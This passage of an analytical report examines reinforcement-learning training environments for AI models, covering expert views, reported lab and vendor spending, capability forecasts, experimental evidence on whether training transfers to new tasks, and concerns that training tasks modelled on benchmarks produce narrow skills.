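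He also accepts that developers can quite easily train models in advance on the common tasks of accountants, analysts and software engineers. The share of unfamiliar problems varies by job. Some jobs were so predictable that older technology automated them, and he gives bank tellers and travel agents as examples. He thinks others, including software engineering, involve unfamiliar problems every day.

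This position is softer than his December one, when he denied that developers could automate even one job with a predefined set of skills. He has also become less dismissive of the plan to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. In June he left that plan for a later essay, and criticized both people who rule out a speed-up in AI research and people who assume it would produce a godlike AI. His view of the learning algorithm has not changed. In December he expected AGI within a decade or two, and the June essay gives no new date.

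### Karpathy on environments and reinforcement learning

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees with Mechanize about the importance of environments but disagrees about how models should learn in them. In an August 2025 post on X, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he called the need for a "large, diverse, high quality set of environments" the core problem of the current era of training. Environments let a model act and see what happens, so it could do better than it would by imitating experts. Yet he described himself as "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically". He distrusts reward functions, the rules that turn an attempt into a score, and thinks people use reinforcement learning for physical skills at most, not for solving intellectual problems. He expects better methods that nobody has properly invented yet, which might store lessons as text before changing a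 model's weights.

Karpathy wrote the post in praise of a new environments hub from the startup Prime Intellect. He is an investor in the company, according to *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025), so he has a financial interest in the optimistic half of his view.

He was harsher in an interview with Patel that October. According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), a reader's summary, he complained that RL reinforces every action in a successful attempt, including the mistakes. The basic method does this, as in the pivot-table example, but the flaw makes learning slow and expensive rather than impossible. The same summary reports that Karpathy went further and doubted that larger models and RL on more kinds of tasks would be enough to supply the abilities models lack. He thought these would take algorithmic breakthroughs.

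His position also complicates Patel's dilemma. If someone invents a better learning method, models may still need realistic places to practise, so today's environments could keep some of their value even if developers discard the graders.

Karpathy has since changed his mind about what coding agents can do. In October 2025, he thought it would take another decade to make agents work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", as 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recounts. Coding has the most environments and the easiest grading of any field, so his surprise is some evidence that RL works better there than he had expected. He does not appear to have withdrawn his criticism of RL as a way to learn. In May 2026, he joined Anthropic to work on pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns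 to predict text, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

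## What laboratories reportedly spend, and what forecasters expect it to buy

Most of what outsiders know about environment budgets comes from leaks, investors and suppliers. The best-known figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion or more on environments over the following year. It also described how OpenAI and Anthropic were teaching models to use Salesforce's customer records, Zendesk's support software and Cerner's health records. According to ForkLog, a news site that relayed the figures, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 on environments and on experts who show models how to do the work, and expected the total to reach $8 billion by 2030.

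Both companies were describing plans. In January 2026, Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was actually paying "tens of millions" of dollars a year for coding and computer-use environments, and projected that the total would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If "tens of millions" means anything from $20 million to $90 million, the total would reach between $60 million and $450 million. Even the top of that range is less than half of the reported $1 billion.

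The two figures may not measure the same thing. Wing VC estimated payments to vendors in two fields, under contracts that Anthropic signed in 2025. The billion was for the year after September 2025, and it could include other fields, experts' pay and environments that Anthropic builds itself. ForkLog says the money pays for building and running virtual applications, so it may also cover computing. Wing VC was also estimating from outside the company, and Anthropic may not have spent the full amount it discussed.

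### Checking the figures against vendors' sales

Kourabi and Patel believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies. Barber and Denain heard that contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Twelve contracts at $1 million a quarter would cost $48 million a year, well within Wing VC's range. Anthropic would have to pay each of the twelve vendors nearly $21 million a quarter to spend $1 billion a year.

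Few vendors seem to have been close to that size. Fleet, a startup that sells copies of business applications, grew from $1 million in annualized revenue late one year to more than $60 million the next, a person with knowledge of its fundraising told The Information. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it took in about $15 million that quarter from all its customers. A billion dollars from Anthropic would therefore require many more vendors, much larger contracts, or a lot of spending that doesn't go to environment startups. But Fleet's growth suggests that an estimate made in January 2026 could be out of date within months.

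The larger data vendors have much more revenue, though only part of it comes from environments. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it (roughly $560 million) from developers of AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report based on a financial document. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the contractors who write and mark the work. In July 2026 it announced it was buying Deeptune, the company with the flight-simulator analogy, so its future sales will mix experts' time and simulated software even more.

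Reports on Chinese buyers also combine spending on environments with spending on other data. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* found at least nine American companies selling Chinese laboratories a total of roughly half a billion dollars of data, of which environments are "a chunk". EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces an estimate of $500 million a year to Forbes and notes that nobody has given a separate figure for environments.

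OpenAI's figures also conflict. Kourabi and Patel think it spends more on data than Anthropic because it is trying to improve so many products at once. It bought hundreds of website copies for its ChatGPT Agent at about $20,000 each, which adds up to several million dollars. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* reports that OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on training data in one year and less in later years. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to reach $8 billion. The forecast may leave out payments to experts, or OpenAI may have changed its plans as it hired its own data team.

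Vendors' sales probably understate how much work goes into environments, because they exclude the salaries laboratories pay to build environments in-house. Kourabi and Patel also suspect that Anthropic encourages many vendors partly so that the vendors' investors will subsidize the product. Anthropic spending hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 looks plausible. The billion-dollar figure comes from a reported discussion, and no public account shows that Anthropic spent that much.

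### Environments are still a small part of the bill

Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion with OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development, about $19 billion in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives the same figure for what training could cost OpenAI that year. OpenAI later raised its forecast to $32 billion for 2026 and around $65 billion for 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

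One billion dollars is 5% of $19 billion and 3% of $32 billion, but this compares one company's spending on environments with another's spending on chips. Anthropic's accounts allow a fairer comparison. *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) notes that it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

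| | Environments and related data | Computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, plans for 2025 | $1 billion, including experts | More than $9 billion for training | Under 11% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $20–90 million, on Wing VC's estimate | $7.33 billion for all purposes | 0.3–1.2% |
| Anthropic, year from September 2025 | $1 billion, as discussed | More than $7.3 billion in January–June 2026 alone | Under 14% |

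Anthropic's computing figures include the cost of serving customers, so environments would be a larger share of what it spends on training than of these totals. The prospectus also gives revenue of nearly $4.6 billion for 2025, about half the figure Amodei gave Patel, which was probably an annual rate based on the latest sales.

Good environments may be scarce even though they account for a small share of spending. A developer with $30 billion of computing can still run short of good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that the limit on his company's revenue was how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality.

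But if laboratories believed that a lack of environments was limiting all their other work, they would probably spend more on them. They could pay vendors several times as much, and the increase would still be small next to their computing bill. Either they can't find enough good tasks at any price, or they expect a better return from chips. The budgets alone don't show which explanation is right. Fleet's sixtyfold growth suggests that vendors can expand quickly when buyers want them to, although it isn't evidence of the quality of what Fleet sold.

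### Better environments may only keep progress on trend

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues against the view that progress will jump suddenly once laboratories replace poor training environments with good ones. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025 and will drive more of it in the next year or two, so anyone who extends the existing trend has already counted them.

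The trend is the sum of many advances, most of which seem very important to the people working on them. If a laboratory stopped finding such advances, progress would slow. So when a researcher reports that the new environments are far better than last year's, Greenblatt treats the reported improvement as the kind needed to keep progress at its usual speed.

He allows for real breaks in the trend. By his count there have been perhaps two in the last 20 years or so: training neural networks at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet, and scaling up text prediction, starting with GPT-1. That is about one a decade, though he would also accept one every seven years or every twenty. If breaks come at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one within a given period is

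chance = 1 − e^(−breaks per year × years)

This gives a 26% chance of a break within three years if breaks happen once a decade on average, 14% if they happen once every 20 years, and 35% if they happen once every seven. These figures cover breaks from any cause, and better environments are only one possible cause.

One objection is that companies only recently started taking environment quality seriously, so most of the benefit is still to come. Greenblatt replies that the people and money have to be taken from other work. If a laboratory moves 50 engineers from another project to environments, it gains only the difference in value between the two projects, and the other one was probably worth doing too. He admits that environments could turn out to be a much better use of resources than any alternative, but sees little public evidence for it.

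Another objection is that laboratories bungle their largest training runs and will progress faster once they stop making these mistakes. Greenblatt agrees that they make them but expects this to continue, because each run is bigger than the last and often uses new machines. He also thinks the possible gain is limited. Getting four times as much out of the same computing would add about half a year of progress, and a company losing more than that to mistakes could train at a quarter of the size until it had solved the problem.

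He is also unimpressed by rumours of a breakthrough in grading at OpenAI. OpenAI's model had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Google DeepMind did about as well, probably without the same technique. He guesses that the breakthrough would add less than three months' worth of progress in software engineering. He expects models to become gradually more helpful in building good environments for themselves.

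The argument is weakest in assuming that laboratories already divide their effort sensibly. They are short of people and of time to test ideas, so they could leave a very good investment unused for a year or two. "Already in the trend" is also hard to refute, because almost any steady progress is consistent with it. Greenblatt's trend is also short. It comes mainly from software tasks that a program can check, and without the noisy results for the oldest models, it covered about two years when he wrote.

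### How the 2025 extrapolation has fared

Greenblatt stressed that ordinary progress would still be fast. Extending the trend, he expected AI systems in three years (2028) to complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month.

So far, progress has been fast enough to reach month-long tasks by the autumn of 2028. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16. Doubling about every eight months from May 2026 would get there by the autumn of 2028,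 and METR's long-run trend from 2019 to 2025 was slightly faster.

His extrapolation therefore looks cautious, if anything. If models reach month-long tasks well before 2028, progress will have been faster than the trend he extended, and people who predicted a jump from better environments will want to credit the environments. They would still need to separate the effect of environments from the effects of larger models and more computing, which grew at the same time.

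Greenblatt underestimated the laboratories' total spending in 2025. He guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion and Anthropic around $6 billion, and reasoned that laboratories could afford to put a twentieth of their spending into environments. OpenAI spent about $34 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion, about twice his guess. A twentieth would be $1.7 billion for OpenAI and about $630 million for Anthropic. The Anthropic figure is many times Wing VC's estimate, so either Greenblatt overestimated how much laboratories wanted to buy in 2025 or vendors had too little to sell them.

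He expected some of the improvement to come from learning to make environments well rather than from larger budgets. This knowledge is less likely to stay useful than a better training algorithm, because a technique for writing tasks that challenge this year's model may be of little use for a model several years from now. If he is right, laboratories will have to keep spending on environments just to stay on trend.

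### How little a model learns from each attempt

Toby Ord, the philosopher whose million-fold estimate Patel put to Amodei, gives a reason to expect less from further purchases. He argues that RL yields very little information per token a model processes because, as Bricken also pointed out, a long series of actions may earn only one score.

Information theory puts a number on this. If a model passes a fraction p of its attempts, the result of one more attempt carries on average

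−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result carries one bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.34 bits when it passes 4 times in 64, and 0.14 bits when it passes 2% of the time. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. If it learned just one bit from each token of ordinary text, it would get 10,000 bits from reading the same number of tokens.

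The comparison gets worse as tasks get longer. An attempt at a week-long project might run to a million tokens and still produce only one pass-or-fail result. Broad job automation depends on work of this length, so Ord's argument matters more for replacing an analyst than for teaching a model to fill in a spreadsheet.

If a model learns little from each attempt at a task, developers need a great many attempts, and most of their budgets will go on running tasks rather than buying them. Scale AI's head of product for environments told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that RL needs much more computing than earlier kinds of training. ChinaTalk cites a study in which generating rollouts took more than 70% of RL training time.

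However, counting bits can exaggerate the problem, because some bits are far more useful than others. Much of the information in ordinary text reflects only the writer's choice between synonyms. A single bit showing whether a method works may be much more useful to a model that has already learned the vocabulary. OpenAI's 18 months of improvement on one base model would be hard to explain if RL's few bits were no more useful than the average bit of text.

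Developers can also get more information from each attempt. A rubric with ten independent pass-or-fail items can return up to ten bits, instead of the one bit from a single pass-or-fail grade. Barber and Denain report that laboratories save successful attempts as worked examples, which a model then learns to imitate word by word. Kourabi and Patel describe OpenAI using records of old runs in a training stage between text prediction and RL. A model learns little new from imitating itself, but its successor can learn from every token of a success that the older model needed 64 attempts to find.

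These techniques make good environments more valuable because they use the detailed rubrics and reusable solutions that careless vendors leave out. They reduce the inefficiency Ord describes but do not eliminate it. A developer with twice as many environments will still need the computing power to train models in them.

### What the forecasts assume about environments

The dates that laboratories give mostly concern AI research. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and that Anthropic projects that in 2027 systems like Claude will find breakthroughs that would otherwise take years. According to thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

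A developer can pursue these targets with a fairly narrow set of environments. Google DeepMind's purchases, for example, have centred on coding and computer use, particularly tasks related to machine learning. A shortage of realistic accounting or insurance environments would hardly delay the development of an automated AI researcher. But to automate most computer-based jobs, the automated researchers would then have to invent a way for models to learn the work those environments don't cover, the step Patel found so implausible.

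Greenblatt was less optimistic than OpenAI about automating AI research. In 2025 he thought full automation of AI research and development within three years was "pretty unlikely" if progress stayed on trend. OpenAI's date falls within that period, though a company could have useful autonomous researchers before it automates all of the work.

Other forecasts depend on environments to very different degrees:

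| Forecaster | Forecast | Role of environment supply |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, May 2025 | AI able to take over a white-collar job: very likely within two years, almost certain within five | Large: developers need data for each kind of task |
| Barnett, 2025 | Agents that can do any computer-based job in 10–20 years | Large: practice must be broad enough to produce general skill |
| Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025 | The same in 20–30 years | Large, for the same reason |
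| OpenAI's target | Autonomous AI researchers by March 2028 | Moderate: mainly coding and research tasks |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Half of month-long, easily checked tasks in three years | Moderate: one of several inputs to the trend |
| Patel, December 2025 | AGI within a decade or two | Small: models need a better way to learn |

The forecasters whose predictions rely most on environments disagree by decades about when broad job automation will arrive. Predicting the date therefore requires knowing how much work each environment teaches a model to do, as well as how many environments the laboratories will buy.

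Mercor, one supplier, told investors that by 2030 less than a third of its revenue would come from the companies that build the leading models, according to 茄子. It expects to earn the rest by testing and training AI systems for startups and large firms, and its fundraising documents already list the bank Citi as a customer. Mercor had an incentive to show investors a wide range of future customers. Still, its forecast hints that it doesn't expect a few laboratories to soon buy enough practice to make a model competent in any office, since a bank would then have little reason to pay for its own training.

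## Whether training on more environments transfers to new tasks

Mechanize's founders are counting on strong transfer, while Patel suspects that it is weak. Both could find evidence for their views, because there are several kinds of transfer. Suppose a model has been trained to do bookkeeping in a copy of one accounting program. The easiest kind is transfer to a new task in the same program, such as reconciling an unfamiliar bank statement. Transfer to a new environment, perhaps a rival program with different menus and rules, is harder. Transfer to a new occupation, such as handling insurance claims, is harder still. The fourth kind is transfer from short tasks to long ones, such as from ten-minute tasks to closing the books for a whole quarter, which takes days.

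*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, separates the first two kinds by defining an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run. By this definition, a supplier who sells a thousand tasks in one replica of a spreadsheet program has sold one environment.

If purchased environments can't cover nearly everything, broad job automation needs the last two kinds of transfer. Most experiments measure the first two.

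### Ten thousand levels of a video game

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, gave each agent the same amount of play, and tested it on new levels. Agents trained on small sets did well on those levels but badly on new ones. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

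In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order and became competent at the first several. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A buyer of environments who watches only the scores on training tasks could likewise mistake competence on those tasks for general skill.

Procgen tested transfer to new tasks in a known environment, and even this mildest kind of transfer took thousands of examples. But its agents started from random weights, with no knowledge of games or anything else. A language model trained on software manuals starts with far more relevant knowledge, so the 10,000 figure is weak evidence of how many spreadsheet tasks it needs. Cobbe and colleagues also found that larger networks did better on unseen levels, which is encouraging for developers of very large models.

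### Practice in one environment

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two kinds of transfer side by side in two small language models from Alibaba's open Qwen family, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). The researchers trained each model in one of five environments: a shopping website, a search engine, a crafting game, a household described in text, or a grid world. They then tested it in all five.

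Transfer within an environment was strong. When the 7B model practised only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. Transfer between environments was weak:

| Model | Average gain in the environment where it practised | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 50.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 7B | 41.5 points | 3.4 points |

The average changes are small, but individual results varied widely. Training on the search engine raised the 7B model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, while training on the grid world cut it to 10.3. In 12 of the 40 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment, the model did worse than before training. Xi and colleagues link the differences to how much background knowledge an environment requires, what observations it provides and which actions it allows.

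Models trained on a mixture of environments did well in all of them, and models trained in one environment after another mostly kept their earlier skills. This helps a developer who plans to cover many kinds of work, but it isn't evidence of transfer to new tasks, because the models had practised in the environments where they did well.

Mechanize's prediction, however, is about practice in thousands of environments, not one.

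### Adding more environments

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced 400 handwritten puzzle environments. Each one generates endless problems of a single type, such as sorting a list or completing a Sudoku, and makes them harder as the model improves. The paper kept 50 environments out of training as a test.

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 1,000 small applications, such as online shops, each with its own database. They had the resources to train on only 526 of them. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) produced 1,978 environments by having AI agents collect real data from the web and write tools for working with it.

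The last two teams tested their models on benchmarks made by others. BFCL checks whether a model calls software functions correctly, τ²-Bench simulates customer-service conversations, and MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark set tasks in real software services.

| Experiment | Model | Training environments | Held-out test | Gain | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Four models, 1.5B to 7B | 1, 4, 16 and 256 | 50 unseen puzzle environments | Higher accuracy with each larger set | Better at 256 than at 16 |
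| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B | 10, 100 and 526 | BFCL, τ²-Bench and MCP-Universe | At 526: 9.6, 6.7 and 0.6 points | Worse than no training at 10, still rising at 526 |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 | Four categories from BFCL, τ²-Bench and MCP-Mark | Average score from 18.4% to 38.5% | Smaller gains after 500 |

Zeng and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. Each of their larger sets of environments contains all the smaller ones, and a single puzzle environment can supply unlimited problems, so the improvement must come from the variety of environments rather than the number of problems. They also trained a 1.5B model on all 400 environments after it had stopped improving on its original data. Its average score on six outside tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training instead added only 0.49 points,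 with over three times as much computing. This is good evidence that variety helps, but all the training and test problems are puzzles with checkable answers.

The rise in *Agent-World* is larger and harder to interpret. About half of it came from one category, web search, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The other three categories rose by an average of about 13 points. The starting score also comes from the untrained model, but the finished model had first imitated 40,000 runs recorded from a stronger ByteDance model, so some of the gain probably comes from that imitation.

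Adding environments may keep improving transfer even though the curve flattens after 500. Going from 10 to 500 environments takes between five and six doublings, while going from 500 to 1,978 takes only about two. The curve would look like this if each doubling added about the same amount, as on the logarithmic trend that Amodei described for training time.

The AgentScaler results in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) are weaker evidence. Fang and colleagues built more than 1,000 simulated domains but didn't report how results varied with the number of domains, and they trained their models to imitate successful runs instead of using RL. The 8B model's score on the telecom tasks in τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, rose from 23.5% to 45.4%, but its overall score on ACEBench, another tool-use test, rose only from 65.9% to 67.4%.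 Customer service also may not have been new to the model. Fang and colleagues report that the databases their system generated for an earlier version of τ²-Bench closely resembled the originals.

### The same models under different tests

Dong and colleagues also tested models from other teams, including one from *EnvScaler* (2026), a project with 191 generated environments. Wang and colleagues had tested it too. The two teams disagreed about which 8B models had improved at calling functions:

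| 8B model | BFCL version 3, tested by Wang and colleagues | BFCL version 4, tested by Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before this training | 53.8% | 40.4% |
| Agent World Model | 65.9% | 40.0% |
| EnvScaler | 36.8% | 47.6% |

In one test, Agent World Model gained 12 points and EnvScaler lost 17. In the other, Agent World Model gained nothing and EnvScaler gained 7.

Part of the difference is that version 4 includes web search and memory. The interface probably matters too. Wang and colleagues made every model reach its tools through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them. In one category that both teams report, Qwen3's score rose after training from 59.6% to 80.4% in Wang and colleagues' tests but stayed at 90.2% in Dong and colleagues' tests. Much of the apparent gain in function calling may therefore have come from learning to use this interface.

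The two teams' results agreed more closely on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, where Agent World Model beat the original Qwen3 by 7 points in one team's tests and 8 in the other's. Training on several hundred synthetic applications therefore seems to have taught the model something that transfers to new tasks, though less than the headline gain on BFCL suggests. Results for models this small are somewhat doubtful when only one team has measured them.

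### Choosing environments that transfer

Surge AI, a data vendor that sells environments, reports transfer from training on a single realistic environment. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the support desk of a fictional computer-parts retailer, with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. After training on 1,000 tasks in this environment, GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, raised its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%.

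It also improved by 4.5 points on part of BFCL, by 7.4 on τ²-Bench's retail tasks, and by 6.8 on Toolathlon, a test of 108 long tasks across 32 applications. The retail tasks are customer service work, which is close to what the model had practised. Toolathlon is less similar to its training, but the gain there amounts to only about seven more tasks.

Mehta and colleagues suggest that quality, variety and realism produced the transfer. They didn't train the same model in a cruder environment, so their experiment can't show whether realism mattered. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared environments and found that realism was not among the main factors in transfer. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared models for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a more realistic simulated household did. Environments transferred better when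 they gave the model more information about their current state and required more complex planning.

If that result holds for office software, faithful copies of a program may be useful mainly for teaching models to use that program. A laboratory that wants its model to use Salesforce should still buy a good copy of Salesforce, but one that wants general skill might do better with cheap, varied environments that require a lot of planning. That would hurt suppliers who charge for realism.

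Training on varied synthetic coding problems can also transfer better than training on real ones. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 25,000 real programming-contest problems with 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The 8B model trained on the synthetic problems did better on mathematics tests, which neither set covered.

The benefit of adding environments also depends on whether they suit the learner. *EnvHarness* (2026) gave a coding agent the same number of environments from three sources. Environments aimed at the agent's current weaknesses helped it most. With unmodified environments, it solved 52.1% of the repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test drawn from real software projects, and with generated ones 50.4%. The agent stored what it learned as written advice rather than by changing its weights, so this is only indirect evidence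 about RL. But it suggests that replacing half of a poorly chosen collection may help more than doubling it.

### From software repair to other occupations

An early result made transfer across fields look easier. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained one of Meta's 70B Llama models only on software repairs. The model read a bug report and the relevant files, then proposed a fix. A simple program scored how closely the text of the fix matched the original programmer's.

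After this training, the model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It also improved in five areas where it had received no RL training: writing functions, using code libraries, reasoning about code, mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained to imitate worked solutions got worse in these areas on average.

Three of the five areas are still programming, and the other two are academic tests rather than jobs. The training was also simpler than work in an environment, because the model wrote a single answer and never ran any code.

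Later results are mixed. Dong and colleagues found that training with their office-style tools improved an 8B model on every coding and research test they tried, without lowering its mathematics scores. But they found that *EnvScaler*'s 8B model, which had been trained with similar tools, scored below the original Qwen3 on two coding tests. These results and the swings that Xi and colleagues measured suggest that RL in one field can help in another, but that developers can't yet rely on it.

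None of these experiments excludes an entire occupation from training. The 8B Agent World Model's score on financial analysis in MCP-Universe rose from 22.5% to 35%, but its training environments included finance. Some habits should carry over from one job to another. In the Surge simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 looked up a product's November orders with a tool that returns at most ten results. It got exactly ten, going back only to November 18, and reported them as the full list. A model that learned to check for missing results would be better at both bookkeeping and claims handling, although it would still have to learn which claims the insurer pays.

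To test this directly, researchers could train one model in accounting, customer support and legal work, then train it on a growing number of insurance tasks. They would train a second model on the same insurance tasks without the earlier practice. If the first model needed 50 insurance tasks to become competent and the second needed 5,000, Mechanize's plan would look sound. If both needed 5,000, Patel would be right that developers have to pay for each skill separately. Most published experiments instead test a model with no practice in the new environment. This is a stricter standard than employers apply to people, who usually get some training.

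### From short tasks to long ones

Small improvements in reliability can greatly increase the chance of completing a long task. If every step has to succeed and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. Raising p from 95% to 98% lifts the chance of finishing ten steps from 60% to 82%, and of finishing a hundred steps from 0.6% to 13%. Practice on short tasks could therefore help with long ones even if it only reduced slips.

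The available measurements are not very encouraging. Wang and colleagues grouped the BFCL tasks by how many function calls they require. Training raised the 8B model's score by 26.7 points on the simplest group, 15.3 on the middle group and 1.1 on the hardest. On τ²-Bench the gains fell less steeply, from 9.3 points to 6.2 and then 4.5. Learning an unfamiliar interface would produce a similar pattern on BFCL, because it helps most on tasks that require little more than making a valid call.

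Even the hard tasks in these studies are short. Wang and colleagues stopped each training attempt after 20 turns. The tasks in *Agent-World* take more than 20 turns on average, and some take over 40, but preparing a quarter's accounts takes far longer, and a mistake in the first week may not surface until the last. Xi and colleagues found a strong benefit on hard tasks from practice on easy ones, but the easy and hard tasks came from the same environment.

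### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests the most capable models on small games whose rules players have to discover for themselves. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the newest model scored 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that presents the game to a model and passes back its moves.

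These scores show that language models can handle some environments that are new to them. But the models come from two companies and probably differ in size, text training, compute and RL all at once. OpenAI hasn't published a list of its training environments. After March, any developer could have built hundreds of similar games for practice. The later scores would then reflect transfer to new games of a familiar kind. If OpenAI built none, the scores would be much stronger evidence that broad practice produces general skill.

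The harness also makes a large difference. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, with no further training, on a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. To measure what environments contributed, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same model, one with game-like environments and one without, and test both on the same harness.

Games also suit these models unusually well because a player can try things quickly and see the results immediately. Work in an insurance office gives slower and vaguer feedback.

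### What small experiments can't settle

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and they had very little RL training. Dong and colleagues used about 5,000 RL tasks. If each task would take a person ten minutes, which is a guess, that is about 830 hours of work. Mechanize's estimate for the GPT-3 moment was 50 million hours, about 60,000 times as much. Even a strong result at the smaller scale wouldn't confirm Mechanize's prediction, and a weak one is little evidence against it.

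Larger models might transfer better, as larger networks did in Procgen. But they might also have less to gain, because a small model can raise its score a lot by learning to call tools in the right format, which the leading models can already do. Xi and colleagues found almost the same average transfer at 3B and 7B parameters, but we can infer little about models hundreds of times larger from two sizes so close together.

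The laboratories have the models, environments and computing power to test whether training transfers to new tasks. Amodei's "substantial generalization" may describe a real result from Anthropic's private runs. To check it, outsiders would need to see how performance on an occupation withheld from training changes as the number of training environments grows. They would also need to know enough about the training data to be sure the occupation was new to the model.

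## Whether environments modeled on benchmarks produce narrow skills

Laboratories publish many scores on coding and office work, but a high score is weaker evidence of general skill if the developer bought training tasks aimed at that particular test. Suppose customers compare new models on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of 500 software repairs. Before its next release, a laboratory finds the repairs its model gets wrong and commissions several thousand similar training tasks, in the same programming language and with the same kind of grader, but none copied from the test. The next model scores much higher and really is better at repairs of this kind, but it may not be any better at deciding what to build. That depends on how well the training transfers to other work, and transfer has been uneven in experiments.

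### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, suspects that this is common. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he was puzzled that models do so well on hard tests while their economic impact is so far behind. He gave the example of a user who asks a coding model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first.

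One of his explanations was that RL makes models too single-minded. The other was that researchers who want good scores on release day take ideas for RL environments from the tests, perhaps without meaning to. Developers have little to decide when they train models to predict text, because they use all the text they can get, but in RL somebody has to choose which environments to build. If models also generalize poorly, they will do well on tests and disappoint at work.

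Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever written and then generate more.

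The comparison is persuasive partly because a student who does that well after 100 hours, a hundredth of the other student's practice, is probably more talented. That student would be the better hire even if the extra practice did the other no harm. The analogy therefore gives a good reason to trust a score less after heavy practice, but no reason to think that practice itself makes a learner narrow.

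Patel saw two possible remedies. Developers could widen their collection of environments to reward judgment and taste as well as contest results, or they could find a method that lets a model use what it learns in one environment to improve at something else. Only the first would require buying more environments.

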